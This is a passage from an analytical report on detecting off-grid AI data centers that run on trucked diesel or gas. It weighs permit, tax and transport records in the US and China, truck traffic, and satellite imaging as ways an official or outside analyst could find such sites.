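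A 500 MW diesel site would emit about 3,200 tons. Gas engines with effective catalysts can emit a tenth as much, or roughly 32 tons at 50 MW and 320 at 500 MW. The smaller gas site might avoid the federal operating permit, though it would usually still need a state permit. Fuel cells emit even less and might stay below 100 tons at 500 MW, but Project Jupiter's developers needed an air permit for their fuel cells.

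An air permit application commonly lists each engine, its fuel and the hours it may run. The operator of a conventional data center asks to run its backup generators for perhaps a few hundred hours a year, while the operator of an off-grid site needs permission for all 8,760 hours. The public can comment on applications for major sources before the agency decides.

Delays in getting an air permit can also make news. Cleanview reports that the cloud company Nebius has struggled to get one for a 400 MW gas plant in New Jersey, and that seven of its nine planned deliveries of computing power to Microsoft depend on the plant. An early or temporary plant could avoid this scrutiny under the exception for portable engines that stay less than 12 months.

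A site that burns enough fuel in a year may also have to report its greenhouse gas emissions. The federal threshold for generators is 25,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent a year, which a 50 MW diesel site would pass in about a month. EPA proposed in 2025 to end this reporting for most industries, so the reports may not remain a useful source.

| US requirement | Threshold | 50 MW | 500 MW | Access |
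|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spill prevention plan | More than 1,320 gallons of oil | Yes, with diesel | Yes, with diesel | Private, but EPA can inspect it |
| Facility response plan | 1 million gallons of oil and one of four conditions | No, with seven days of diesel | Only if it meets a condition | Regulator |
| Chemical inventory report | 10,000 pounds | Yes | Yes | Public on request, with exceptions |
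| Federal LNG safety rules | No minimum, but final consumers are exempt | Probably not | Probably not | None |
| Fire permit under the model code | 60 gallons of diesel or LNG, or 200 cubic feet of CNG | Yes, where adopted | Yes, where adopted | Varies |
| Federal operating permit for air pollution | Usually 100 tons a year of one pollutant | Yes with diesel, perhaps not with gas | Yes, except perhaps with fuel cells | Public |

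### Electricity regulators may have no file

An off-grid site can fall outside the rules written for power plants and large electricity users. EIA's annual survey of generators covers only grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more. In Texas, users of 75 MW or more must tell the grid operator if on-site backup generators could meet at least half their demand, according to *Off-Grid Data Centers*, a 2026 report by the American law firm Troutman. That requirement is part of a law on connecting large loads to the grid, so it would not apply to a site that never connected.

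Lawmakers are loosening these rules further. Troutman reports that New Hampshire passed laws in late 2025 that let companies generate and sell power without regulatory oversight if their facilities have no link to the grid. The DATA Act, a Senate bill introduced in January 2026, would exempt private off-grid plants from regulation by the Department of Energy and the federal energy regulator. Troutman presents these changes as a way to build faster. They would also make the government rely more on fuel, tax and pollution records for information about such sites.

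### China's waybills and satellite tracking

Chinese rules require more information about where each load goes. The Ministry of Transport's *Measures for the Safety Administration of Road Transport of Dangerous Goods*, in force since January 2020, require the shipper to give the carrier a list that names the goods, the recipient and the destination. The carrier then prepares a paper or electronic waybill for the driver to carry. Both companies must keep their documents for at least 12 months.

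China also requires satellite positioning on trucks that carry dangerous goods, under rules that the transport ministry and two other agencies issued in 2014. Carriers must connect their monitoring systems to a government network and keep the position data for at least six months.

| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Destination on the transport document | Not required by the basic federal rules | Required |
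| Vehicle tracking | Mostly the carrier's choice, apart from driver logs | Required, with a connection to the government |
| Minimum time companies keep transport documents | Two years for shippers, one for carriers | One year |

With both sets of data, a Chinese official could in principle list every tanker that unloaded at a particular address. The list's reliability would depend on how many carriers used electronic waybills and how accurately they filled them in. An American official could compile the same list only by finding the right carriers and asking each for its records. Neither country gives foreign governments or the public access to this information.

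### A known contract with an unknown site

Superior Plus did not name the customer or the location when it announced its 135 MW contract, so an investigator would need another record to find the site. The air permit might give the location if the applicant used a recognisable name, but developers often apply through a subsidiary created for the project.

Fuel records can also show that a site burns fuel but not that it runs computers. In Texas, a mine could file the same diesel return as a data center. Even an accurate return combined with an air permit would show only that the site had a power plant running day and night.

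Cleanview has shown that an outsider can learn a lot by combining records. Its founder reviewed hundreds of permits, regulatory filings and other documents to find data centers with their own power plants, then used satellite images to check which ones developers were building. The US Senate asked him for a briefing and then began investigating many of the companies he had identified. However, his sources covered projects whose developers had sought permits or publicity, so his success is weak evidence that an outsider could find sites whose developers had sought neither.

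Government agencies hold better data but rarely combine it. In the United States, tax files record fuel loads, emergency planners hold tank volumes, air regulators keep engine lists, and transport agencies keep truck registrations. Confidentiality laws restrict how tax officials can share their data. Agencies do cooperate when revenue is at stake. According to Tax Notes' *Comments Requested on Fuel Terminal Operator Report*, the federal government, the states and the fuel industry worked together on the system that tracks fuel through terminals.

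Texas could search for these sites using only some of these records. It could list every bonded user that burned more than 5 million gallons of diesel in a quarter, then compare the names with air permits for continuous generation. A 50 MW diesel site would pass that threshold in its first full quarter. Many of the names would be mines, drilling companies and construction firms, but a company with no obvious reason to burn so much fuel would be worth a visit. No equivalent list exists for trucked gas, because fuel used in a stationary generator normally isn't subject to the road taxes that lead states to collect this data.

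### When the state is hiding the site

A government that hides its own data center can read all of these records and keep them from everyone else. American rules still create some records of official fuel use. Under IRS instructions, terminals use a Defense Department identification number to report loads carried by military vehicles, and the eCFR's spill rules apply to federal agencies as well as companies. But the federal shipping-paper rules do not cover government employees who drive government trucks on official business. In China, the transport ministry's 2013 regulations on dangerous goods exclude military shipments.

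Falsifying the records would take effort because fuel accounts have to balance. A terminal's report to the IRS includes opening stock, receipts, deliveries and closing stock. Omitting the deliveries to a 500 MW diesel site would leave a gap of about 24 million gallons a month. If the terminal listed those deliveries under another customer, the totals would still balance, so foreign inspectors would also have to check whether that customer had burned the fuel.

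Inspectors could make such checks only if an agreement gave them access to terminals, carriers and fuel users. Without access, other governments would depend on company disclosures and on informants or intelligence. A military fuel service would have no shareholders to report to, as a listed supplier does. Wasil and colleagues suggest espionage as a way to get grid data, and spies could also obtain a terminal's loading records or a trucking company's position data. They would learn more from one month of either than from a complete set of registrations and insurance certificates.

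Challenge inspections under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would not remove this difficulty, because the state under suspicion would hold the fuel records that could justify an inspection.

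## Would the traffic be noticed from the road or from orbit?

People who cannot see a supplier's records can still watch the trucks. A 50 MW diesel site produces about 20 truck movements a day, which few people other than its neighbours would notice. A 500 MW site produces 196 with diesel or 480 with CNG, and anyone living on the last few miles of road would notice them. Tanks and trailer yards are easier to find from orbit than trucks because they stay in place, but it is harder to work out what the fuel is for.

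### How much truck traffic the roads already carry

*Detecting Moving Trucks on Roads Using Sentinel-2 Data* (Fisser, Khorsandi and colleagues, 2022) compared satellite detections with official counts from 26 German stations, most of them on motorways. The stations counted an average of 63 articulated trucks in ten minutes of mid-morning traffic. The station at Crailsheim-Süd, on a smaller main road, counted roughly three or four. If mid-morning truck traffic is one and a half times the 24-hour average, those counts correspond to about 6,000 and 340 trucks a day.

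The table shows how much each site would add. The figures for the minor rural road and the industrial road are assumptions.

| Road | Trucks a day | 50 MW, diesel | 50 MW, CNG | 500 MW, diesel | 500 MW, CNG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor rural road (assumed) | 50 | +40% | +96% | +390% | +960% |
| Main road at Crailsheim-Süd | 340 | +6% | +14% | +58% | +140% |
| Industrial road (assumed) | 1,000 | +2% | +5% | +20% | +48% |
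| Average of the German stations | 6,000 | +0.3% | +0.8% | +3% | +8% |

Ordinary variation in motorway traffic would hide even the largest of these increases. At one station near Braunschweig, the ten-minute count was 206 on a Tuesday in April 2018 and 4 on a Sunday in May. The deliveries stand out only off the main roads.

### What residents and road agencies notice

Anyone driving behind a fuel truck can find out what it carries. American trucks that haul fuel in bulk display diamond-shaped warning placards, usually with the number 1993 for diesel (and several other fuels), 1972 for LNG or 1971 for CNG. A free guidebook for emergency crews explains the numbers.

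At 500 MW, a diesel tanker would pass a house on the access road every seven minutes on average, day and night, or a CNG trailer every three minutes. A heavy truck can easily wake someone in a roadside house. At 50 MW, residents would hear six or seven diesel tankers or 16 CNG trailers in an eight-hour night.

A delay at the gate would make the traffic more obvious. If the gate of a 500 MW CNG site closed for half an hour, five trailers would line up outside, taking up more than 300 feet of road. At a diesel site, two tankers would line up.

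Road agencies might see the damage first. Engineers measure wear in standard axle loads, each equal to one pass of an 18,000-pound axle. A full five-axle tanker counts as about 2.4 loads, so 98 tankers a day add up to 86,000 loads a year. At that rate, a rural road built for 300,000 loads would wear out in three and a half years. It would last more than 30 years with the deliveries for a 50 MW site. CNG would wear the road out sooner because it requires more trailers, and an empty trailer still weighs well over half as much as a full one.

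Oilfields are the closest comparison. New York State's environmental department estimated in 2011 that developing a horizontal shale gas well could take about 1,150 loaded heavy-truck trips. A 500 MW diesel site would receive that many every 12 days for as long as it ran. In 2013 the Texas transportation department announced plans to turn more than 80 miles of paved road in oil-producing counties back into gravel, because trucks were breaking up the roads faster than it could afford to repair them. Local officials objected, and the department put the plan on hold. Traffic to many wells caused that damage, so a single 50 MW site would probably not cause a similar dispute.

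Crashes would also draw attention. On the 90-mile haul, tankers supplying a 500 MW site would drive 6.4 million miles a year. Large trucks in the United States are involved in roughly 160 police-reported crashes per 100 million miles, which implies about ten crashes a year for this site, perhaps two of them with injuries. For a 50 MW site, the same rate implies about one a year. Most would happen far from the site, but a tanker crash brings police, fire crews and often a reporter.

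Planning offices might have had no warning of the truck traffic. Many American authorities ask for a traffic study when a development adds about 100 vehicle trips in its busiest hour, but a 500 MW site averages only eight truck movements an hour with diesel and 20 with CNG.

### What satellites can resolve, and how often they pass

An image's resolution is the width of ground that one pixel covers. Sentinel-2, a European mission whose images are free, has a resolution of 10 metres in visible light and passes over the same place about every five days. The best commercial images have a resolution of about 30 centimetres. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026) recommends 50 centimetres or better for identifying the parts of a data center.

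| Object | Approximate size | Pixels at 10 m | Pixels at 3 m | Pixels at 50 cm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tank truck with its tractor | 20 by 2.6 m | 2 by ¼ | 7 by 1 | 40 by 5 |
| Parked CNG trailer | 14 by 2.5 m | 1½ by ¼ | 5 by 1 | 28 by 5 |
| Single tank for a week's diesel at 50 MW | 15 m across | 1½ across | 5 across | 30 across |
| One of three tanks for a week's diesel at 500 MW | 30 m across | 3 across | 10 across | 60 across |

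Free Sentinel-2 images could show the three large tanks as a group of bright spots, but not a tanker parked beside them. A yard for 40 CNG trailers would cover about 74 pixels, enough to see that someone had cleared and surfaced the ground but too few to count the trailers. An analyst could count both tanks and trailers in an image with 50-centimetre resolution. The tanks would appear in any clear image because they do not move.

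Clouds reduce the number of usable images. Sentinel-2 passes over a given place about 73 times a year, and if half of those passes are cloudy, about 36 usable images remain. Commercial fleets have more satellites, but clouds block their images too. *Spatial Temporal Analysis of Traffic Patterns during the COVID-19 Epidemic* used 3-metre images from the company Planet to track traffic in five cities and districts, with one result every 7.1 days on average.

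Watching a known site by satellite costs far less than searching the country in detail for an unknown one. The Federation of American Scientists puts the price of commercial images at roughly $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre. At $15, imaging the contiguous United States once, about 8 million square kilometres, would cost $120 million. A recent image of one site costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. A government with its own satellites would not pay these prices, but it would still have to choose where to look.

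### Tests of truck detection

*Truck Traffic Monitoring with Satellite Images* (Kaack, Chen and Morgan, 2019) describes software trained to find trucks in images with 31-centimetre resolution, mostly of the New York Thruway. In tests on 14 images from New York and California, which showed 541 trucks on the road, the software usually counted too few. In about half of the tests, the official daily average for truck traffic lay within or very close to the middle half of the model's estimates. The paper calls the work a proof of concept and says the sample is too small for a statistical claim.

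The software ignored trucks in parking lots because Kaack and colleagues wanted to measure road freight. An analyst watching a data center would want to count parked trucks.

Sentinel-2 instead detects trucks by their movement. A truck covers at most a quarter of any one pixel, but the sensor records blue, green and red light about half a second apart. A truck travelling at 80 kilometres an hour moves 11 metres between one colour and the next, which leaves a short trail of coloured pixels. Fisser and colleagues calculate that a truck must travel at least 54 to 72 kilometres an hour, depending on its length, to leave a full trail. A tanker slowing down for a gate or standing at an unloading bay is too slow to detect.

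Their method worked well on fast roads with dark surfaces. Its F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed trucks and false alarms, averaged 0.74 over ten areas, ranging from 0.36 in Kenya to 0.88 in Poland. In Germany, the satellite counts rose and fell with the official ones (a correlation of 0.82) but were too low on 81 percent of dates and averaged 35 trucks instead of 63. After snowfall in February 2018, the method found almost no trucks at several stations where traffic was normal.

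On quiet roads, however, the satellite count was often too high. This happened about half the time when official counts were in the lowest quarter, probably because false detections continue even when there are few trucks. This is a serious weakness for watching an access road, where few trucks are present at once. At 30 miles an hour, a truck takes ten minutes to drive five miles, so a five-mile access road to a 500 MW diesel site would have an average of only 1.4 trucks on it.

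*Detecting Moving Vehicles on Sentinel-2 Imagery Using Semi-Automatic Labeling* (Buthmann, Poucin and Anger, 2026) describes a more recent detector, which is restricted to motorways and trunk roads because detection on anything smaller "hardly seems achievable". The researchers trained it on moving vehicles that they labeled automatically using pairs of images taken 30 seconds apart. Its F1 score was 0.53, though on a different test from that of Fisser and colleagues. The weekly and monthly traffic patterns it found matched those from California's road counters.

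The main recent advance is in coverage. In *Vehicle speed dataset for the major European road network*, Adamiak, Fendrich and colleagues (2026) extracted 32.8 million vehicle records from free Sentinel-2 images of 39 countries, taken between 2022 and 2026. They also published the software, so anyone can repeat the work. The records do not separate trucks from other vehicles, and the median speed of 104 kilometres an hour suggests that many of the vehicles are cars. The method also misses parked vehicles and those darker than the road.

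Satellite estimates of truck traffic are much more accurate for roads with past traffic counts. *Commercial Vehicle Traffic Detection from Satellite Imagery with Deep Learning* estimated hourly truck traffic on Swiss freeways with an average error of 58 percent for sections without past counts and 4 percent for sections with them. A newly built access road would have no past counts.

Commercial systems offer finer images and more frequent reports. HeiGIT's *New Paper “Deep learning enhanced road traffic analysis”* describes software that finds individual moving vehicles in Planet's SuperDove images of German and Polish highways. The researchers checked its speed estimates against drone footage and GPS data. In *Truck Traffic Indices*, Energy Aspects advertises daily satellite-based figures for trucking in the United States, China and Europe. The company, which sells the figures, says they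 correlate strongly with demand for road diesel, but they are too broad to reveal any one site.

Other sensors may be more useful for observing the site itself. Radar satellites can take images at night and through cloud. Thermal sensors detect heat, and a 100 MW off-grid site gives off about 264 MW of it in the base case, including the generators' waste heat. HotSat-2, a commercial thermal satellite launched in March 2026, has a resolution of up to 3.5 metres. The Federation of American Scientists expects images at that resolution to show useful signs of buildings and equipment, but it lists thermal monitoring of data centers as a subject for future research.

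### How many trucks one image would show

If each tanker stops for an hour, a 500 MW diesel site has an average of 4.1 tankers on site at any moment, or 3.8 if slightly larger tankers reduce deliveries to 92 a day. If the trucks arrive at random, a single high-resolution image has a 98 percent chance of showing at least one tanker and a 77 percent chance of showing three or more.

At 50 MW, an image would show only 0.4 tankers on average, and two out of three images would show none. The chance of finding a tanker in at least three images is about 70 percent with ten independent images and 98 percent with 20.

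Catching CNG deliveries in a satellite image depends less on timing. If each trailer stays four hours, every image would show about 40 parked trailers at a 500 MW site and about four at a 50 MW site.

These probabilities assume that each image is an independent, random sample of the site's activity, but a single satellite usually passes at the same time of day. Adamiak and colleagues note that Sentinel-2 crosses at about 10:30 in the morning, local solar time, and many commercial imaging satellites also keep to a fixed hour. Suppose a terminal's morning rush doubles the number of tankers at the site around that time. Every image would then show about eight tankers instead of four, and an analyst who treated that number as typical would estimate a load of 1,000 MW. More images taken at 10:30 would only increase the analyst's confidence in the wrong estimate. If the busy period came at another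 hour, the estimate would be too low.

Satellite images taken over several weeks sample different days of the week. A satellite that returns every five days covers all seven in 35 days. But clear images are more common in good weather, so they provide less evidence about deliveries during storms.

Kaack and colleagues correct for the hour with a factor taken from roads that have permanent counters:

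Trucks per day = 24 × trucks in the image ÷ (hours needed to drive the stretch × hour factor)

An hour factor of 1.5 means that traffic at that hour is 1.5 times the daily average. On the five-mile access road, seeing one truck in an image would imply 96 a day, two would imply 192, and none would imply zero. The true number for a 500 MW diesel site is 196, but a single image is almost useless for estimating it because each truck seen or missed changes the estimate by 96. The factor can also be wrong in places with unusual rules. Kaack and colleagues' model predicted Sunday traffic poorly in Germany, where trucks largely stay off the roads that day.

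To estimate daily deliveries from the average number of tankers on site, an analyst also needs to know how long each one stays. An average of four tankers on site could mean 128 loads a day if each stays 45 minutes, or 48 if each stays two hours. In the base case, those deliveries would support about 650 MW and 245 MW, respectively.

Parked CNG trailers are even harder to interpret. Forty trailers could be supplying a 500 MW site where a new one arrives every six minutes, or a 50 MW site with four in use and a day and a half of gas in the other 36. Two images taken a few hours apart would help tell these cases apart, because the larger site would have replaced nearly all its trailers in that time.

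### What looks the same from above

Many ordinary places receive a lot of fuel. To recognise a data center, an analyst has to rule them out.

| Place | Why it looks similar | What could set it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel depot | Large tanks and queues of tankers | A pipeline, railway or dock that supplies it, and no large cooling plant |
| Mine | Diesel generators and steady deliveries | Pits, waste heaps and trucks taking ore away |
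| Drilling site | Heavy traffic and temporary generators | A rig that moves on after weeks or months |
| Military base | Fuel storage, generators and restricted access | Aircraft or vehicles that use the fuel, if they are visible |
| Remote power plant | The same tanks, engines and trucks | Power lines to its customers |
| Cryptocurrency mine | Almost everything, including the cooling | Possibly nothing visible from outside |

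Steady fuel deliveries with no product leaving are the mismatch most likely to draw attention. A 50 MW diesel site takes in about 91,000 tonnes of fuel a year, but the data center sends its results over a fibre-optic cable and the trucks leave empty. A mine that burned as much fuel would ship out ore or metal, and a factory would ship out goods.

That clue takes time to confirm because an image cannot show whether a tanker is full or empty, so tankers leaving a data center look like tankers leaving a depot. To tell the two sites apart, analysts would have to follow the trucks, or find a pipeline or railway that supplied the tanks.

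Trucks could also lead an analyst to mistake an off-grid data center for a warehouse. The Federation of American Scientists advises that a building as large as a data hall is probably a warehouse if only trucks and loading areas are visible around it. An off-grid data center would also need generators and cooling equipment, but an analyst who saw the trucks first could apply the rule before checking for that equipment.

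Military bases are the hardest sites to judge because they have good reasons to store fuel and restrict access, and much of their fuel leaves in vehicles or aircraft that a satellite may miss. Foreign analysts could still look for cooling equipment and generators much larger than the base seems to need.

### How Epoch AI and the Federation of American Scientists use images

Epoch AI finds data centers through news reports, rumours and existing databases, then checks them against satellite images, building permits and other local documents, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Analysts identify the type of cooling equipment and count the units and fans. A model then estimates power from the number and size of the fans. For Meta's Prometheus site in Ohio, Epoch AI combined images of the cooling equipment with land-use maps and permits for gas turbines.

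The cooling method works wherever the electricity comes from, so it could help check fuel deliveries. Epoch AI says the true cooling capacity can be twice or half its estimate, depending on fan speed. If the estimate were 100 MW, the real figure could be between 50 and 200 MW, and a diesel site would need between 10 and 39 tankers a day. Seeing that many tankers arrive at a site with no power line would strengthen the case that it made its own electricity.

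In November 2025, Epoch AI's data center catalogue covered an estimated 15 percent of the AI computing capacity that chip makers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI says some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumours or databases, and that many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. A secret 50 MW site would fall into both groups. 404 Media quotes Epoch AI's warning that it may not know who uses a data center's chips even when it understands the site well, because the rental deals are sometimes secret.

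The Federation of American Scientists used images to check companies' claims about their sites. In April 2025, the developer Khazna announced that the steel structures of its data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed unfinished foundations. The Federation also compared aerial photographs of xAI's Colossus site in Memphis with permits. It reports that xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines, but photographs from a flight in spring 2025 showed 35. By October, after public complaints and a new permit for 15 permanent turbines, a satellite image showed 12.

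The Memphis case suggests that outsiders might expose an off-grid site by counting the generators, which stand outdoors, and comparing the total with the number on the permit. But the people who paid for the flight already knew where Colossus was. The Federation says satellite images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch because the buildings can look too generic. It also warns that nearby power equipment may belong to someone else and that images reveal nothing about the chips inside.

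The Federation considers images better for tracking construction than operation. Once a site is finished, vehicles may be the main sign of activity, and the Federation considers them weak evidence because they show only that staff are probably there. That judgement is fair for a car park, but a yard where dozens of gas trailers keep changing position is more informative. Neither of the Federation's two case studies involved fuel deliveries by truck.

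Koopmanschap and Barten recommend using satellite images as a first filter, then looking for other evidence to confirm the results. To find a data center that runs on delivered fuel, analysts could start by searching free images for new tanks or yards far from any pipeline. They could then buy detailed images of the few sites they couldn't explain and compare them with permits, company statements and reports from people nearby. They would still need a way to rule out large numbers of farms, quarries and depots.

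### Deliveries to a site that already burns fuel

One objection is that fuel deliveries would attract less attention at an existing industrial site. Neighbours there expect heavy trucks, and analysts may already have labelled the tanks and generators as part of a mine or factory. New deliveries would then add to an existing pattern of traffic.

Total fuel use would still rise. A mine with a 25 MW load burns about 39,000 gallons of diesel a day, or five tankers. Another 50 MW would raise that to 15 tankers a day, with no increase in ore production to explain it. At a site that already burned enough fuel for 500 MW, another 50 MW would add only 10 percent, which a change in production could plausibly explain.

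An observer would also need to know how much fuel the site used before. Archived satellite images can show when new tanks, generators or cooling equipment appeared. Free images cannot show how many tankers were at the unloading bays, and detailed images of an unremarkable mine may be rare. The most reliable comparison would come from several years of the supplier's sales records, which a host government could obtain much more easily than a foreign analyst could.
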